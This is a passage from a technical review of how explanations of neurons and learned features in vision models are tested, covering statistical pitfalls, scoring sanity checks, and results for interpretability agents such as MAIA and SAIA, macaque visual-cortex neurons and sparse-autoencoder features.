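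√( *s*ₚ²/*P* + *s*ᵢ²/(*P* *k*) ).

More pictures per prompt shrink only the second term. These are the results for *s*ₚ = 0.20 and *s*ᵢ = 0.15:

| Prompts | Pictures per prompt | Total pictures | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.079 |
| 10 | 5 | 50 | 0.067 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 0.035 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 0.201 |

A researcher learns less about a concept from 50 pictures generated from one prompt than from ten pictures generated from ten prompts. CoSy uses 50 pictures from one prompt per label. Kopf and colleagues repeated this with ten random seeds for six classes and got almost the same AUC each time. So 50 pictures are enough to measure the response to that prompt, but a prompt with a different setting or wording might produce a different response.

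Treating every picture as independent can make weak evidence look strong. If each of the 20 vase prompts produced five nearly identical pictures, 40 of 50 high pictures and 15 of 50 low pictures would be above the threshold. Fisher's test on the 100 pictures would give a two-sided probability below 1 in 100,000, compared with 0.07 for the 20 prompts, even though the extra pictures add almost no evidence. The researcher should first average the scores for each prompt and then test the 20 averages. If the prompts are matched, each pair counts as one observation.

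### Keeping the best of many hypotheses

The 2% figure for coin flips applies to a single test of one hypothesis. If a researcher tests ten useless hypotheses on separate sets of 20 images, the chance that at least one of them reaches 15 matches is about 19%. The best of the ten will have a predictiveness score of 0.67 on average.

Automated methods run into this problem because they search for a hypothesis that passes. SAIA has up to ten rounds to find one, so it can replace hypotheses that fail and report one that passed by luck. For comparison, Li and colleagues had ten agents without self-evaluation each propose an explanation, then kept the one with the highest predictiveness score. SAIA still did better, even though this method also had ten chances.

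Zaigrajew and colleagues' method, LINE, scores about 20 candidate concepts per neuron on five pictures each and keeps the one with the highest average. If all the candidates were equally good and the neuron's responses had a standard deviation of 0.20 between pictures, the winner's average would be about 0.17 too high. The bias should be smaller when one candidate is clearly better than the rest.

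Filtering has a similar effect on the average for a whole method. Ji and colleagues discard concepts with below-average activation rates and then recompute the average for the rest. In one network, this verification step raised the average rate from 72.9% to 86.3%. Some of the discarded concepts were surely wrong, but removing the lowest values from any list raises its average, even if those values were low by chance.

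An evaluation can also favour a labelling method that optimises the same score. INVERT, one of the methods that Kopf and colleagues compare, chooses the label with the highest AUC on photographs, so they warn that their own AUC may favour it. For a ResNet-50 classifier, INVERT had a slightly higher AUC than its rival CLIP-Dissect (0.96 against 0.95) but a lower mean difference (4.6 against 5.0).

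The best remedy is a fresh prompt set. Once the search has ended, a language model that has seen none of the earlier prompts writes 20 new ones, and the researcher scores the chosen hypothesis on them once, with the threshold and the test already fixed. If the hypothesis now gets 15 matches, the coin-flip figure of 2% applies again. Making new pictures from the old prompts is not enough, because any accidental pattern in those prompts, such as more lamplight in the high set, would return. Writing another set whenever the first one gives a disappointing result also defeats the purpose.

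If a fresh set is impossible, the researcher can require stronger evidence. To keep the overall risk for ten tests below 5%, each test must meet a 0.5% level, which means 17 matches out of 20 instead of 15.

### High scores for wrong hypotheses

Ruling out chance does not make the hypothesis right. In the earlier example of freely written prompts, the false hypothesis about flowers got 17 matches out of 20. Fisher's test gives that result a two-sided probability of 0.003, so the two sets do differ, but because of the room rather than the flowers. A fresh prompt set will give the same wrong answer if the language model puts flowers indoors again.

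A hypothesis that is too narrow can still get a perfect score. If a unit responds to all flowers, the hypothesis "tulips" has a predictiveness score of 1 in a test that compares tulips only with pencils and feathers.

Huang and colleagues, who worked on language models, give names to the two ways in which an explanation can be wrong. One neuron with the explanation "days of the week" failed to activate on "Thursday", which fits the explanation. That is a Type I error. The neuron also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia, which doesn't fit, and that is a Type II error. Each type lowers a different score:

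precision = (items that fit and activate) / (items that fit)

recall = (items that fit and activate) / (items that activate).

The F1 score combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only if both are high. The tested GPT-4 explanations had an average F1 of 0.56.

To find Type I errors, Huang and colleagues had a language model list 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and put each into a sentence. To find Type II errors, they searched a large body of text for anything that activated the neuron, then had the language model judge whether each item fit the explanation.

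In the vase example, the two weak high images are Type I errors and the three strong low images are Type II errors. That makes precision 8/10 and recall 8/11, but this recall covers only the kinds of image that the prompt writer thought of. To find other Type II errors, someone has to look at the photographs that activate the unit most. SAIA's agent sees ten of these photographs when it revises a hypothesis, but they do not count towards the predictiveness score.

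The scores also differ in how they treat hypotheses that are too narrow or too broad. Suppose 50 of 1,000 photographs show flowers, including ten with tulips, and 200 show plants of any kind, including the 50 with flowers. A unit responds at 0.90 to every flower and at 0.10 to everything else. If ties count as half, the results are:

| Hypothesis | Precision | Recall | AUC | Difference of averages | F1 | Correlation |
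|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulips (too narrow) | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Flowers (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Plants (too broad) | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.46 |

Precision, the AUC and the difference of averages barely separate "tulips" from "flowers", if at all. Recall doesn't separate "plants" from "flowers". F1 and correlation penalise both errors heavily. The correlation here is the ordinary one between the responses *a* and labels *c*, which are 1 for photographs that fit the hypothesis and 0 for the rest:

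*r* = Σ (*a*ᵢ − *ā*)(*c*ᵢ − *c̄*) / (*n* *σ*ₐ *σ*_c),

where *ā* and *c̄* are the averages and the two *σ*'s are the standard deviations.

### Sanity checks for the scores

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this idea into two general tests and applied them to 18 scoring methods. They started with the correct labels for a unit, which mark the inputs that contain its concept. In the missing labels test, they deleted half of these labels at random to imitate a hypothesis that is too narrow. In the extra labels test, they added random labels until there were twice as many, to imitate one that is too broad. A usable score should fall in both tests. A method passed if its score fell for more than 90% of units in both tests, on real units from vision and language models and on simulated ideal ones.

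These are the shares of real units whose scores fell:

| Score | Labels missing | Extra labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, like SIEVE's activation rate | 46% | 99.8% | Fails |
| AUC, as in CoSy | 53% | 99.99% | Fails |
| Difference of averages | 60% | 99% | Fails |
| Accuracy, like the predictiveness score | 24% | 70% | Fails |
| Recall | 99% | 0% | Fails |
| F1 | 94% | 99.8% | Passes |
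| Overlap (intersection over union) | 94% | 99.8% | Passes |
| Area under the precision–recall curve | 96% | 99% | Passes |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | Passes |
| Correlation | 99% | 99.9% | Passes |

The other eight methods either failed or gave inconclusive results. Correlation passed when calculated on all inputs, but it failed on a sample drawn half from the strongest activations and half at random. On that sample, the score fell for only 60% of units in the extra labels test. The GPT-4 explanations that Huang and colleagues examined got their high original scores on this kind of sample.

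Most failures occurred with rare concepts. If a concept appears in 1% of photographs, a hypothesis that never predicts a strong response is 99% accurate. In the simulations, every method except recall could detect the extra labels when the concept was in more than a tenth of the inputs. Half of the images in a contrast set show the attribute, so the predictiveness score shouldn't have this weakness there. It still can't detect a kind of error that neither set includes.

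Oikarinen and colleagues consider passing these tests necessary but not sufficient. Cosine similarity passes, for example, even though adding a constant to all of a unit's responses changes it. The researchers also measured how well each method ranked correct explanations above incorrect ones on units with known functions, mostly class outputs. Correlation did best, scoring 0.88 out of 1. AUC, computed as in CoSy, scored 0.76, and the difference of averages scored 0.70. The methods might rank differently on hidden neurons.

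Missing labels are hard to avoid with generated images, because a test like CoSy's treats all the control photographs as lacking the concept, although some of them show it. A score that missing labels hardly affect is useful there, but it doesn't show when a hypothesis is too narrow, such as "tulips" for a unit that detects flowers. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest measuring precision on generated pictures and recall on existing data, then combining them into F1, as Huang and colleagues did for text. For the vase unit, this means adding a step to the contrast test in which people count how many of the photographs with the strongest responses fit the hypothesis.

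People could also label the whole photo collection, which would let the researcher compute the correlation directly. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, estimate that this would cost about $600 for one explanation of one neuron, with three people labelling each image. The raters they hired were also wrong about 13% of the time. If 50 of 50,000 photographs show a concept, a rater with that error rate would find about 44 of them and wrongly add about 6,500 others.

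They reduced the cost by having people label mainly the photographs that matter most to the correlation. They picked these using the neuron's response and an image–text model's prediction about the concept, then weighted each photograph to correct for the uneven sampling. This needed about a thirtieth of the labels that random sampling did. Combining the raters' answers with an estimate of their error rate cut the cost by another factor of about five, bringing the estimate for the whole study from $108,000 down to $720.

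## What the tests have found

Results are easiest to judge for detectors that researchers built themselves, because they know the correct description. Two groups have tested interpretability agents on such detectors.

### Artificial neurons with known functions

Rott Shaham and colleagues built 85 artificial neurons to evaluate their agent MAIA. Each neuron uses Grounding DINO, a detector that searches an image for whatever a written phrase describes. The neuron's response is the detector's confidence that the phrase applies. Some neurons respond to one concept, such as stripes. Others respond to either of two concepts, such as trains or instruments, or to one concept only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash.

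MAIA and the captioning system MILAN described the neurons, and human experts used MAIA's tools to describe a quarter of them. Online workers then compared two descriptions at a time and picked the one closer to the true description. For a neuron that detects tails, for example, they might choose between "fluffy and textured animal tails" and "circular objects and animals".

| Comparison | How often workers chose the one named first |
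|---|---|
| MAIA or MILAN | 73% |
| Experts or MILAN | 83% |
| MAIA or experts | 53% |

The 53% is probably best read as a tie. The paper reports a 95% confidence interval of ±0.001 for it and ±0.0004 for the 73%, but an interval as narrow as the second would require several million judgments, so these figures are presumably not 95% confidence intervals. The percentages also combine all three types of neuron, so they don't show how often MAIA identified the leash.

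Generated images seem to contribute to MAIA's results. Rott Shaham and colleagues found that MAIA's descriptions predicted responses better when it could use both generated images and the photographs that produced the strongest responses than when it could use only one of the two. Replacing the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the newer DALL-E 3 also improved the descriptions.

### SAIA's 130 models

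Li and colleagues built 130 models to test their agent SAIA. Each model combines an object detector, *O*, with a second model that checks for an attribute. For an image *x*, the combined model returns

- *O*(*x*) if it finds both the object and the attribute
- (1 − *α*) *O*(*x*) if it finds the object without the attribute
- a low random score if it does not find the object.

The number *α* sets how strongly the model relies on the attribute. Suppose the detector gives every vase 0.80 and the attribute is flowers. A vase without flowers then scores 0.40 at *α* = 0.5 and 0.08 at *α* = 0.9.

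The paper's account of *α* is inconsistent. It describes multiplying the score by *α* when the attribute is missing and treats higher values as stronger reliance, but multiplying by 0.9 would hardly change the score. The appendix calls *α* = 1 "no discount", yet reports that accuracy collapses as *α* rises above 0.5. The results make sense if *α* is the share of the score removed when the attribute is missing, as in the formula above.

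There are 18 types of attribute. The printed lists add up to 131 models, one more than the stated total:

| Kind of attribute | Types | Models | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 5 | 25 | A bus detector that prefers red buses |
| Material | 2 | 6 | A vase detector that prefers ceramic |
| Setting | 6 | 33 | A bird detector that prefers beaches |
| State of the object | 1 | 7 | A vase detector that prefers vases with flowers |
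| Gender or age of a person | 4 | 30 | An apron detector that prefers women |
| The same, with the association reversed | – | 30 | An apron detector that prefers men |

In Li and colleagues' tests, SAIA's average predictiveness score rises steadily over successive rounds of self-evaluation at both *α* = 0.5 and *α* = 0.9, and approaches the score of the correct description. It far exceeds the scores of three alternatives: a MILAN-style description of the strongest images, a MAIA-style agent with the same tools but no self-evaluation, and the best of ten such agents. Scores are lower at *α* = 0.5, where SAIA also takes more rounds to level off.

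This comparison favours SAIA somewhat, because the agent revises its conclusion until it passes a test very similar to the predictiveness score. A separate comparison avoids this problem by having GPT-4 choose which of two candidate descriptions is closer in meaning to the correct one. At *α* = 0.9, GPT-4 chose SAIA's description 59% to 62% of the time, depending on the alternative, where 50% would mean no preference.

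Both results can be right, because a description can predict scores well without naming the attribute the researchers built in. If a vase detector relies on living rooms, "vases near sofas" will predict most of its scores. GPT-4 might still pick a vaguer description that mentions rooms.

### Reliances that run against stereotype

SAIA's predictiveness scores were lower for the models with reversed associations, such as an apron detector that gives higher scores when men wear the aprons, but they still rose over the rounds. Li and colleagues suggest that the agent's language model has its own biases, which may keep it from proposing unusual hypotheses.

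Another reason could be that the image generator tends to draw men when it draws people in ties. If a tie detector responds more strongly to ties on women, nearly all the pictures of people in ties get low scores, and the agent has few high-scoring ones to compare them with.

Faulty pictures also lower the score of a correct conclusion. If two of the ten pictures in the high set show men instead of women and everything else works perfectly, the predictiveness score falls from 1 to 0.90. Scoring the correct descriptions of these 30 models separately would show how much of the shortfall comes from the pictures.

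### Models that rely on two attributes

Ten further models rely on two attributes each. SAIA did well on the five that need both, but struggled with the five for which either attribute is enough:

| Model needs | Agent | Found neither | Found one | Found both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both attributes | MAIA | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Both attributes | SAIA | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Either attribute | MAIA | 3 | 2 | 0 |
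| Either attribute | SAIA | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Only one of SAIA's four failures on the either-attribute models fits Li and colleagues' suggestion that the agent stops once it has found one attribute. In the other three, SAIA found neither. For a detector that responds fully to wooden benches and to any bench on a beach, it concluded that the model responds most strongly to "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings".

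One likely reason is that each attribute hides the effect of the other. Suppose a share *p* of the benches in the test images are wooden, both on beaches and elsewhere, and the score drops by *D* when the model's condition is not met. The average gap between benches on beaches and benches elsewhere is then

*D*(1 − *p*) if either attribute is enough

*D p* if the model needs both.

With *D* = 0.72 and *p* = 0.8, the gap is 0.14 in the first case and 0.58 in the second. The 0.8 is invented, but image generators probably draw most benches in wood if the prompt doesn't name a material. If half of the benches in the prompt list were metal or stone, the smaller gap would rise to 0.36.

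There were only five models of each kind, so the difference between four successes and one could be due to chance (two-sided Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.21).

### MAIA's labels in trained networks

Nobody knows the correct description of a neuron in a trained network, so researchers have to judge a label by how well it predicts responses. Rott Shaham and colleagues compared the average responses to the generated images that fit each label best and least. These are the gaps for ResNet-152, an image classifier, from its first layer to its last block:

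| Part of the network | Neurons | MILAN | MAIA | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 10 | 3.85 | 3.75 | 4.67 |
| Block 1 | 15 | 0.09 | 0.09 | −0.18 |
| Block 2 | 20 | 0.06 | 0.12 | −0.12 |
| Block 3 | 25 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 2.01 |
| Block 4 | 30 | 3.37 | 5.36 | 5.90 |

Neurons in different parts of the network respond on different scales, so the gaps are only comparable within a row. MAIA clearly outperforms MILAN only in the last block. In blocks 1 and 2, none of the labels, including the experts', predict the neurons' responses well. These neurons may respond to patterns that are hard to put into words, or the generated scenes may not vary those patterns enough. In block 3, the experts' labels do much better than MAIA's, but the experts labelled only about a quarter of the neurons.

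Another way to test a label is to see whether acting on it helps. Rott Shaham and colleagues used a classifier trained on pictures of four dog breeds, where each breed usually appeared against one kind of background. The test pictures changed the pairings, so a classifier that relied on backgrounds would make mistakes. MAIA experimented on 50 informative neurons and kept the 22 that it judged to respond to a breed whatever the background. The researchers then trained a new final layer on those neurons alone:

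| Neurons used | Accuracy on the test pictures |
|---|---|
| All 512 | 73.1% |
| The 50 most informative | 77.9% |
| 22 chosen at random from the 50 | 70.5% |
| 23 chosen by GPT-4V from the strongest images alone | 69.0% |
| 23 chosen using MILAN's descriptions | 78.6% |
| 22 chosen by MAIA | 83.7% |

MAIA itself runs on GPT-4V, so the 14.7-point difference between their results is good evidence that the experiments helped. A controlled contrast set is meant to show whether a neuron responds to a dog or its background. A statistical method that could use balanced pictures, in which breed and background were not linked, chose 22 neurons that reached 86.5%.

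*Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reports that rerunning the MAIA agent with GPT-4o cost about $65 for 100 neurons in one network and $116 for 100 in another. On the first attempt, the agent produced no description for about 10 neurons in the first network and 20 in the second.

Researchers still use MAIA. *AnyBottle* (2026) includes a version that labels learned features, with instructions to prefer one to three prompts or edits per experiment. Experiments that small take little compute, but the agent must combine several of them to balance background factors.

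### CLIP and YOLOv8

In trained models, SAIA found that CLIP relies on classrooms and laboratories, and that YOLOv8 gives higher scores to certain views of bikers and to pedestrians near crosswalks.

Li and colleagues then looked for real photographs with and without each attribute. The table compares the average scores for both kinds of image:

| Model and concept | Generated: with / without | Gap | Real: with / without | Gap |
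|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.25 / 0.23 | 0.02 |
| CLIP, scientist | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.21 / 0.17 | 0.04 |
| CLIP, wine glass | 0.27 / 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.21 / 0.20 | 0.01 |
| YOLOv8, biker | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.18 / 0.03 | 0.15 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.49 / 0.07 | 0.42 |

All five gaps have the same direction in real photographs as in generated images, which is encouraging, but their sizes differ considerably. In real photographs, the gaps for CLIP are smaller and the gaps for YOLOv8 are larger. CLIP's gap for wine glasses nearly disappears, though its true size could be anywhere from almost zero to almost 0.02 because the averages are rounded.

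For wine glasses, most of the change comes from the images *with* the attribute, whose average falls from 0.27 to 0.21. The generator may have produced unusually clear, typical examples. For pedestrians, most of the change comes from the images *without* the attribute, whose average falls from 0.33 to 0.07.

The larger gap for pedestrians doesn't necessarily mean that YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks more in real photographs. A generator asked for a pedestrian on a plain street will probably draw one large, unobstructed person. In real photographs, people may be farther from the camera or more often half hidden when there is no crosswalk, and YOLOv8 would miss many of them for that reason alone.

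Selecting photographs by attribute tests whether a result holds for real images, but it does not control the background. Editing the photographs could restore some control. A researcher could replace the crosswalk in each photograph with plain asphalt, leave the pedestrian untouched, and compare the scores before and after the edit.

### SIEVE's activation rates

On the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, an average of 86.3% of the pictures generated from SIEVE's labels produced a response in the labeled neuron's top 1%. The figure for CLIP-Dissect, the best of the earlier methods Ji and colleagues tested, was 57.9%.

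SIEVE's 72.9% without verification is fairer to compare with the other methods than its 86.3%, which leaves out the labels it discarded. Some of the remaining 15-point lead may come from testing easier neurons, because the version without verification still removes neurons that lack a clear preference.

The final layer offers a check against known answers, because each unit there is a class output with a name. Ji and colleagues measured the similarity between each method's label and the correct name, using CLIP's text vectors:

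| Method | Similarity to the correct name, final layer | Activation rate, second-to-last layer |
|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 0.719 | 46.1% |
| WWW | 0.771 | 50.2% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.787 | 57.9% |
| SIEVE without verification | 0.766 | 72.9% |
| SIEVE | 0.791 | 86.3% |

Verification raised the similarity of SIEVE's labels to the correct names from 0.766 to 0.791, so it seems to remove some wrong labels. But the complete method is barely ahead of CLIP-Dissect on this measure. It has a large advantage only in activation rate, which its own filter selects for.

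SIEVE also had a higher activation rate than CLIP-Dissect in a network trained on satellite images, at 75.5% compared with 43.2%. Both rates were lower than in a network trained on ordinary scenes, where SIEVE had 84.4% and CLIP-Dissect had 56.9%. Ji and colleagues attribute the lower rates to the image generator, whose pictures differed from real satellite images in perspective and texture.

In one of their examples, a test without a low set may not distinguish a neuron that detects cat eyes from one that detects cat faces. Neuron 39 in ResNet-50 responds to images of cats, most strongly around the eyes, and switching it off mainly lowers the network's accuracy on cats and related animals. "Cat eyes" is a plausible label, but generated pictures of cat eyes usually show the rest of the face too, so a neuron that responds to cat faces could have the same activation rate and the same effect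 when switched off.

A low set of cats with their eyes closed or hidden would help tell the two apart. If the neuron responds just as strongly to these images, its response doesn't depend on visible eyes.

### Neurons in the visual cortex

Lad and colleagues used 15 image prompts per description to test their descriptions of 438 macaque neurons in V1 and 205 in V4.

Text-to-image models are poor at putting a feature in an exact place. A computer therefore rotated, resized and shifted each generated picture to find the version with the most extreme predicted response. Lad and colleagues counted a description as successful if the neuron's best picture reached a given percentile of its responses to 1.2 million photographs. They applied the same search to random photographs for comparison:

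| Area | Target | Neurons | Generated pictures | Random photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4 | Above 95th percentile | 205 | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4 | Above 99th | 205 | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| V4 | Below 5th | 166 | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V4 | Below 1st | 166 | 78.9% | 0.0% |
| V1 | Above 95th | 438 | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1 | Above 99th | 438 | 80.6% | 0.7% |
| V1 | Below 5th | 343 | 56.6% | 23.5% |
| V1 | Below 1st | 343 | 47.8% | 4.0% |

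The success rates count the best of 15 pictures, which makes them look better than the typical picture would. If a neuron gets 15 random photographs, the chance that at least one exceeds its 95th percentile is

1 − 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 54%,

even without any rotating or resizing. For the 99th percentile it is about 14%. The figures for random photographs are far lower, so they probably reflect a typical photograph rather than the best of 15.

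Most of the results would hold under a best-of-15 comparison, since 84.4% is far above the 14% expected from luck. The exception is suppression in V1, where 56.6% of neurons fell below the 5th percentile and luck could account for about 54%. The 47.8% that fell below the 1st percentile is better evidence that some of the descriptions work.

Lad and colleagues suggest that language is too coarse to describe what suppresses V1 neurons. This may be part of the explanation, but language worked as well in V1 as in V4 for describing features that *excite* neurons. The V1 experiments also used grey images, while the V4 experiments used colour. The researchers used V4 neurons to develop their instructions for writing descriptions, and they did not systematically test other wordings.

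Even the 99th percentile is a fairly loose standard, because about 12,000 of the 1.2 million photographs exceed it. The descriptions came from the top 15, so a picture can pass while exciting the neuron much less than those photographs did.

A vague description could also fit many neurons. A separate analysis partly addresses this by testing whether neurons that respond similarly to the original photographs also respond similarly to the generated ones. The correlation between the two patterns of similarity was 0.49 in V4 and 0.25 in V1. The descriptions therefore preserve some of the differences between neurons, more so in V4.

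All these responses are predictions from the digital twin, not recordings from the monkeys. Choosing the picture with the most extreme prediction also tends to select cases where the twin's prediction is too extreme. Recording the monkeys' responses to the chosen pictures would show how large this effect is.

### Edited pairs for sparse-autoencoder features

Some recent evaluations of sparse-autoencoder features use existing photographs instead of newly written scenes. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) first identify features that match attributes people have labelled in photographs, then change one attribute in an image and check whether the matching features respond.

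They made two sets of image pairs with the image editor Flux2:

- *synCUB* substitutes one attribute of a bird, such as a spotted breast for a plain one, and keeps the bird's pose and background. It covers 45 attributes.
- *synCOCO* removes all instances of one kind of object, such as an umbrella, from an everyday scene.

An automatic classifier checked the edits, and people discarded the failed ones. An editor asked to remove an object may leave it in, but this check catches many of those cases.

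An attribute may correspond to several features, so the matching procedure can combine them, and the group counts as active if any of its features is active. Let *Δ*₊ be the change in the share of images that activate the group for the *added* attribute, and *Δ*₋ the change for the group that matches the *removed* one. The score is

*Δ*₊ − *Δ*₋.

Suppose the edits replace birds' plain breasts with spotted ones. The "spotted" group goes from being active in 10% of the images to 60%, while the "plain" group falls from 70% to 30%. The score is 0.5 − (−0.4) = 0.9. (These percentages are invented.) Features that react to something else in the picture, such as the bird's beak, would add nothing to the score.

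Features that matched the labels well did not always score well on edited images. With one common type of sparse autoencoder, increasing the number of features from 128 to 2,048 improved the match to the bird labels, but the score on edited images peaked early and then fell sharply. In everyday scenes, three of the four types also scored lower on edited images at the largest sizes, although their match to the labels had improved or levelled off. A feature can match "spotted breast" in the original photographs because it detects a species that usually has one, and the edited images help show whether it detects the species or the spots.

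Klotz and colleagues also tested whether the score distinguishes real features from meaningless ones. It dropped almost to zero for an untrained autoencoder and for random activations. Of two measures from earlier research, one hardly distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones, and the other gave the untrained one a higher score.

Edited pairs keep the scene fixed, so they control background factors better than separately generated pictures. Their main limitation is that they cover only attributes someone has already labelled, whereas a prompt set can test a new claim, such as "cat eyes", as soon as someone thinks of it.

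### Predicting responses to similar photographs

Gu and colleagues had a language model predict which of two similar photographs activates a feature more. This test needs no generated or edited images. They selected 1,000 features for each combination of dataset and image encoder, and five pairs of photographs for each feature.

Given only a written description, the model was right 59% to 63% of the time on photographs of birds and cars and 71% to 74% of the time on the more varied images of ImageNet, compared with 50% for guessing.

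Gu and colleagues also gave the language model pictures reconstructed with the feature's activation changed. Adding these reconstructions to strongly and weakly activating examples raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points in seven of the eight combinations and lowered it by 0.7 points in the other.

The written descriptions seem much less informative here than in the macaque study, where pictures based on them drove 96% of neurons above the 95th percentile. The studies differ in many ways, but the choice of comparison images probably explains much of the difference. A description such as "a bird with a pale tail" may be enough to generate a picture that produces a stronger response than 95% of all photographs, but it won't help to choose between two birds that both have pale tails.
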